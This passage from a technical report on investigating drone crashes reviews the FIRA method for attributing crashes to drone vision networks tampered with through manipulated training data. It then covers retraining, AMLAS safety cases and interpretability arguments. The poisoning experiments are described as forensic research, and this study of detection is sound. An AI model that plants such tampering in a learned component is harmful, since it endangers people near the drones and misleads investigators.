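where *B* is the available bandwidth, *T* is the module's normal interval, *w* is its number of connections as a share of the best-connected module's, and ΔD is how fast its readings are changing. For example, a module with 20 connections has a *w* of 20/92, or 0.217, while the battery module has 2/92, or 0.022. If both were equally steady, the battery module would send a tenth as many messages relative to its normal rate. That could leave an investigator short of evidence about a battery fault that developed slowly. The formula also appears to contain a mistake, because doubling the bandwidth doubles the interval, when a faster link should allow more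 frequent messages.

After a crash, FIRA looks for the first abnormal motor command, such as a sudden change in power. It then traces the messages sent just before that command back from the motors, module by module, to a sensor. It ignores any path on which no message travelled at the time. The resulting chains averaged eight modules. A typical one ran from the camera through the learned component to the attitude controller and the motors.

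If the learned component is in the chain, FIRA rebuilds it by inserting the last weights received before the crash into the ground station's older copy. An existing detection tool then checks the rebuilt model for tampering.

This method would not suit the invented accident well even if the network had been learning. The drone descended normally for up to 15 seconds, so its first abnormal motor command would probably have come at the impact. An investigator would do better to start the trace from the descend command.

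### Forty-eight crashes with the same culprit

Huang and colleagues tested FIRA on 48 simulated crashes. They used two open-source autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot, with two firmware versions of each, and four missions: landing, avoiding obstacles, navigating locally and following a target. The crashes therefore cover only 16 combinations of firmware and mission, each at three bandwidths. In every case, someone had manipulated what the drone saw during training so that the model learned a wrong association. FIRA correctly attributed 46 of the 48 crashes (95.8%).

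The attributions in the table cover all four firmware versions, but the other columns cover one PX4 version. "Induced errors" is the share of relevant test pictures that the model got wrong because of the tampering.

| Mission | Correct attributions | Smallest share of neuron groups sent | Induced errors in the full model | Induced errors in the rebuilt model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 11 of 12 | 14.6% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
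| Avoiding obstacles | 12 of 12 | 7.3% | 61.1% | 15.9% |
| Local navigation | 12 of 12 | 7.5% | 56.3% | 13.8% |
| Following a target | 11 of 12 | 7.3% | 95.9% | 11.2% |

Huang and colleagues report that sending 5% of the neuron groups was enough to detect the tampering, but the smallest number in their main results is 70 of 960 groups, or 7.3%. The 5% may come from a case study in which they describe sending 50 groups, although their results for that case list 70. Even 14.6% was not always enough for landing, the mission closest to the invented drone's. In one landing case, FIRA detected that the model had been altered but missed the output category that caused the crash.

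The other failure occurred on one target-following mission, where FIRA detected the tampering with about 70 groups and with about 150, but not with about 100. The extra groups behaved normally and masked the signs of tampering in the first 70. An operator therefore can't assume that sending more of the model will improve the evidence.

The last two columns show that the rebuilt model is a poor copy of the one that flew. The tampering misled the full target-following model on 95.9% of the relevant pictures, but it misled the model rebuilt from 70 groups on only 11.2%. The rebuilt model may still differ enough from an untouched one for a detector to pick up the difference, but it would probably give the right answer on the picture from the crash, and an investigator who relied on that test might wrongly clear the component.

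A more serious weakness is that the model had been tampered with in all 48 crashes, so a program that always blamed the model would have scored 48 out of 48. Huang and colleagues did measure the models before the tampering and found few or no induced errors, which is a partial control. But they report no crashes caused by wind, a flat battery or a broken motor while the model was working properly, and therefore don't report how often the model would be wrongly blamed.

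The false positive rate matters a great deal if tampering is rare. Suppose tampering causes 50 of 1,000 crashes, and FIRA detects 96% of those but also wrongly attributes 10% of the other 950 to the model. It would attribute 143 crashes to the model, 48 correctly and 95 wrongly, so only about one attribution in three would be right. If FIRA were tested on 48 crashes that tampering did not cause and attributed none of them to the model, we could be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below about 6%.

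Georgia Tech's announcement, *Research Gets to the Core of AI Drone Crashes*, reports that FIRA "distinguished cyberattacks from environmental or mechanical issues" in its tests. The experiments in the conference paper don't support that, since none of the crashes had an environmental or mechanical cause.

A fair test would also include drones that carried a tampered model but crashed for another reason. FIRA can show that the learned component was active and had been tampered with, but it can't confirm that the component misread the last camera picture, because the pictures never reach the ground. It also doesn't re-run the flight with a correct output. If a gust brought down a drone with a tampered model, FIRA could detect the tampering, find the model in the causal chain and wrongly attribute the crash to it.

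All the flights were simulated, and all four missions used the same network design, MobileNetV2, with camera input. Huang and colleagues state these limits and leave transformers, a newer type of network, for future work. They also assume a secure radio link without jamming, and acknowledge that losing too many messages can break the causal chain.

The causal graph is the best-supported part of the work. In all 48 cases, the graph drawn before the flight contained the complete path that led to the crash. Building the graph from firmware alone could help investigators when a manufacturer is slow to cooperate, and would work just as well for a drone whose network never changes.

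### Recomputing the bandwidth

Huang and colleagues justify sending only part of the model with a calculation that mixes up its units. They take a layer with 960 groups of 1,440 weights, at 4 bytes per weight:

960 × 1,440 × 4 = 5.53 million bytes, or 5.53 MB

For 17 such layers they give "80 Mb", about 15 times the capacity of a typical drone link. The correct total, at 5.53 megabytes per layer, is 94 megabytes, or 752 megabits. A link at the top of their range, 5 Mbit/s, would take 150 seconds to send 752 megabits, so a model that updated every second would need about 150 times that link's capacity. The correction strengthens the argument for sending less.

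However, the starting assumption overstates the network's size. Seventeen layers of that size would have 23.5 million weights, while the standard MobileNetV2 has about 3.5 million in total. The whole network is therefore about 14 MB, which takes 22 seconds to send at 5 Mbit/s. That is too slow for an update every second, but it might be acceptable for a drone that updates its model every few minutes.

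The paper's average time of 1.8 seconds for a partial update is also doubtful. Seventy groups of 5,760 bytes come to 3.2 megabits, which would take 32 seconds to send at 0.1 Mbit/s. Compression might explain some of the difference, but the paper doesn't mention any. If 32 seconds is right, a drone that learned something dangerous 20 seconds before it crashed would not finish sending the update that recorded the change.

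### Grounding the fleet and correcting the fault

The repair depends on what caused the crash. A wet lens may need a heated cover, and a drone that fails to carry out a hover command needs a correction to its conventional software. Neither fault requires a new network. A model error may require new training data, a narrower operating limit or a second sensor.

The operator has to act before the repair is ready. Drones with the same weights will probably make the same error, and the hash identifies which drones have them. The operator can ground or restrict these drones, but any restriction must be enforceable. A rule against landing on low-contrast obstacles would be useless, because the drone can't recognise them. The operator could instead have a remote pilot check the live picture of every pad before the drone descends. If people also miss the obstacle in that picture, grounding is safer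 until the drone has another way to detect it.

Before retraining, engineers should add the accident to the tests and confirm that the old network fails it. They should also vary the scene, because a network can memorize five particular frames without improving at anything else. For the invented drone, they might stage 300 pads with dull obstacles of different shapes in different light. If the retrained network passed all 300 tests, and the tests were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that its failure rate in such conditions is below 1%. Engineers should keep these pictures out of the training set.

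The retrained network can make errors that the old one did not. Suppose the old network was wrong on 200 of 10,000 test pictures and the new one is wrong on 150. The new network may have corrected 120 errors and made 70 new ones. If most of those 70 pictures show wet pads, the manufacturer has replaced a problem in dim light with one in the rain. Engineers should therefore compare the two networks' results on each picture as well as their total errors.

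New weights need thorough checking even when the program that runs the network hasn't changed. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) gives an example from ordinary software. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file, and 8.5 million Windows systems failed. According to Shaw, the company's initial analysis was essentially that it had validated the code months earlier and had released only data. New weights are also data, but they change a drone's behaviour far more than most configuration files would.

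After retraining, engineers must re-verify everything that depended on the old weights. They rerun the full test set on the flight computer and repeat the simulated accident. A monitor that looks for unusual internal numbers needs new thresholds, because the retrained network produces different numbers. The explanation methods also need retesting, since they may no longer be faithful to the network.

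The manufacturer then has to find out whether the authority must approve the new weights or only needs to be told about them. It shouldn't assume that the old approval covers them. The Malloy T005's developers assumed something similar about their paperwork.

### Updating the safety case with AMLAS

After an accident, the manufacturer also has to find out which claims in the drone's safety case have failed. The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building a safety case for a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version. Each of its six stages supplies a reusable pattern of claims that the developer fills in with evidence. The table applies the stages to the pad network.

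| AMLAS stage | Question for the pad network | Possible change after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Which part of the drone's safety depends on the network? | Give some of the task to a second sensor |
| 2. Requirements | How often may it score an obstructed pad at 0.95 or more? | Add a separate limit for low-contrast obstacles |
| 3. Data | Do the pictures cover the conditions in the requirements? | Collect more dull obstacles |
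| 4. Learning | Why did the developers choose this model? | Retrain, and record why the new version is better |
| 5. Verification | Does it meet the requirements with pictures the developers never used? | Add the accident and its variations |
| 6. Deployment | Does it still meet them on the drone, and will anyone notice if it stops? | Repeat the tests on the flight computer and add a monitor |

If verification reveals conditions in which the network fails, the developer may have to return to earlier stages to rewrite the requirements and collect new data. An accident can send the developer back further, to the hazard analysis. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose designers reviewed the original hazard analysis after clinical use revealed hazards they had not identified. The developer repeats the deployment stage for every update.

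Under AMLAS, verification should be independent of development, and the verification pictures should include more than the usual share of difficult but realistic cases. The accident scenario should be among these cases, and the people who retrain the network should not see the exact verification pictures. AMLAS does not specify how many pictures are enough. Paterson and colleagues list precise safety metrics, the justification of data requirements and monitoring through the system's life among the open questions. In aerospace, a team that included one of the developers of AMLAS has applied the whole method to a wildfire alert system.

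AMLAS mainly covers networks trained on labelled examples, such as the pad network. For a drone that learns to steer by trial and error, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts all but the first stage of AMLAS. Because there is no fixed data set to correct, the developer writes plans for training, internal testing and independent verification. The drone learns from experience in a simulator, so after a crash the engineers may have to correct the simulated wind before they retrain the drone.

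Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated wheeled vehicle. One of their requirements shows how easy it is to word one incorrectly. It forbids the vehicle from hitting the obstacle "on any mission with probability of 0.1". They presumably mean that at most 10% of missions may end in a collision, but read literally, the requirement is for the vehicle to avoid the obstacle in only 10% of missions.

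A good argument about the network does not cover the whole drone. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes a companion method, SACE, whose eight stages cover the complete system in its surroundings. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) place AMLAS under SACE, and both under an ethical argument about how to balance safety against values such as privacy and fairness. For the delivery drone, this argument would have to justify keeping pictures of customers' gardens for investigators to use.

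*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on systems that change after approval. It proposes templates for safety cases that developers update from live measurements, including when an outside supplier changes the model. The paper is mainly about generative AI, and its case study is a government system for evaluating tenders. The templates would matter more for a drone that sends pictures to an outside language model than for one with frozen weights. The paper also lists comparative arguments, which claim that a system is no worse than an existing baseline. Such an argument is weak after a crash, because the baseline is the version that crashed.

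Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a way to regulate, and that without the right attitude they can become a paper exercise. A review after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 highlighted that danger. The Airspeeder's safety case contained false statements, which a tidier structure would not have corrected. An investigator should therefore check that each claim has evidence, and also check the evidence itself.

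### Arguing that the explanations are good enough

A manufacturer that promises investigators will be able to explain the network's decisions needs evidence for that promise. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a structure for the argument. Its top claim, that the model is "sufficiently interpretable in the intended context", rests on claims about method, context and format.

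For the investigator of the invented accident, the argument might go as follows. The method is right if it explains individual scores, as counterfactuals do, and if tests show that it is faithful to the network used on the flight. The context is right if the investigator can obtain the frames, weights and software after a crash, even if the manufacturer has gone out of business. The format is right if a person who knows aircraft but not neural networks can use the result. The earlier trial, in which two analysts separately had to find the same change to the picture, would be evidence for the method, but it would be evidence for the format only if the analysts had the same background as real investigators.

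Ward and Habli illustrate the pattern with a system for diagnosing eye disease. One network turns a scan into a map of the tissues, and another uses the map to suggest a diagnosis. Doctors can check the map because it resembles a step in their reasoning, although nobody has explained either network. The labelled regions in the landing system NEUROSYMLAND have the same advantage. Such a design would satisfy a doctor or a pilot more easily than an investigator, who still has to find out why the first network mislabelled something.

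The pattern requires separate evidence that an explanation is convincing and that it is faithful. Ward and Habli cite research showing that even explanations that closely match a model can mislead people, partly because they may not capture causes. The pattern sets no minimum level of faithfulness, and Ward and Habli had not yet evaluated it with practitioners when they published it.

The purpose of the explanation affects how much the argument has to prove. In *Interpretability requirements*, Ward contrasts projects that need to explain accidents with projects that must put predicting the model's behaviour first because an accident is unacceptable. A delivery drone that descends near customers requires both explanation and prediction, but a method that explains a single crash well may predict very little.

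### What an explanation can support

Jia, McDermid and colleagues conclude in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* that explanations are valuable evidence in a safety case but can't assure safety by themselves. The same limit applies to drones. An explanation is more useful for disproving a safety claim than for proving one. If it shows that the pad network relies on white edges, and a test with a yellow-edged pad confirms this, the claim that the training data was complete is false. But an explanation showing that the network used the part of the picture containing the obstacle in 50 cases doesn't prove that it will do so in the next.

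The retrained network's error rate has to come from tests, but explanations can help engineers decide what those tests should vary. The old network had presumably passed a large test too, but that test did not contain enough of the conditions that caused the crash. Some engineers would still leave explanations out of the case for returning to service, because a large enough test would measure the error rate directly. Shaw makes a related point about generative AI, whose statistical basis limits any assurance to statements of probability.

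Suppose the investigator concludes that low contrast caused the false scores, but the real cause was the white edge. The manufacturer sets up its 300 test pads with dull obstacles, and all 300 pads have white edges. The new network could pass every test and still fail on a customer's yellow-edged pad, because the tests were designed around the wrong cause. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by including some pads that differ in ways that should not matter if the explanation is correct, and by reopening the investigation if the network fails on them.
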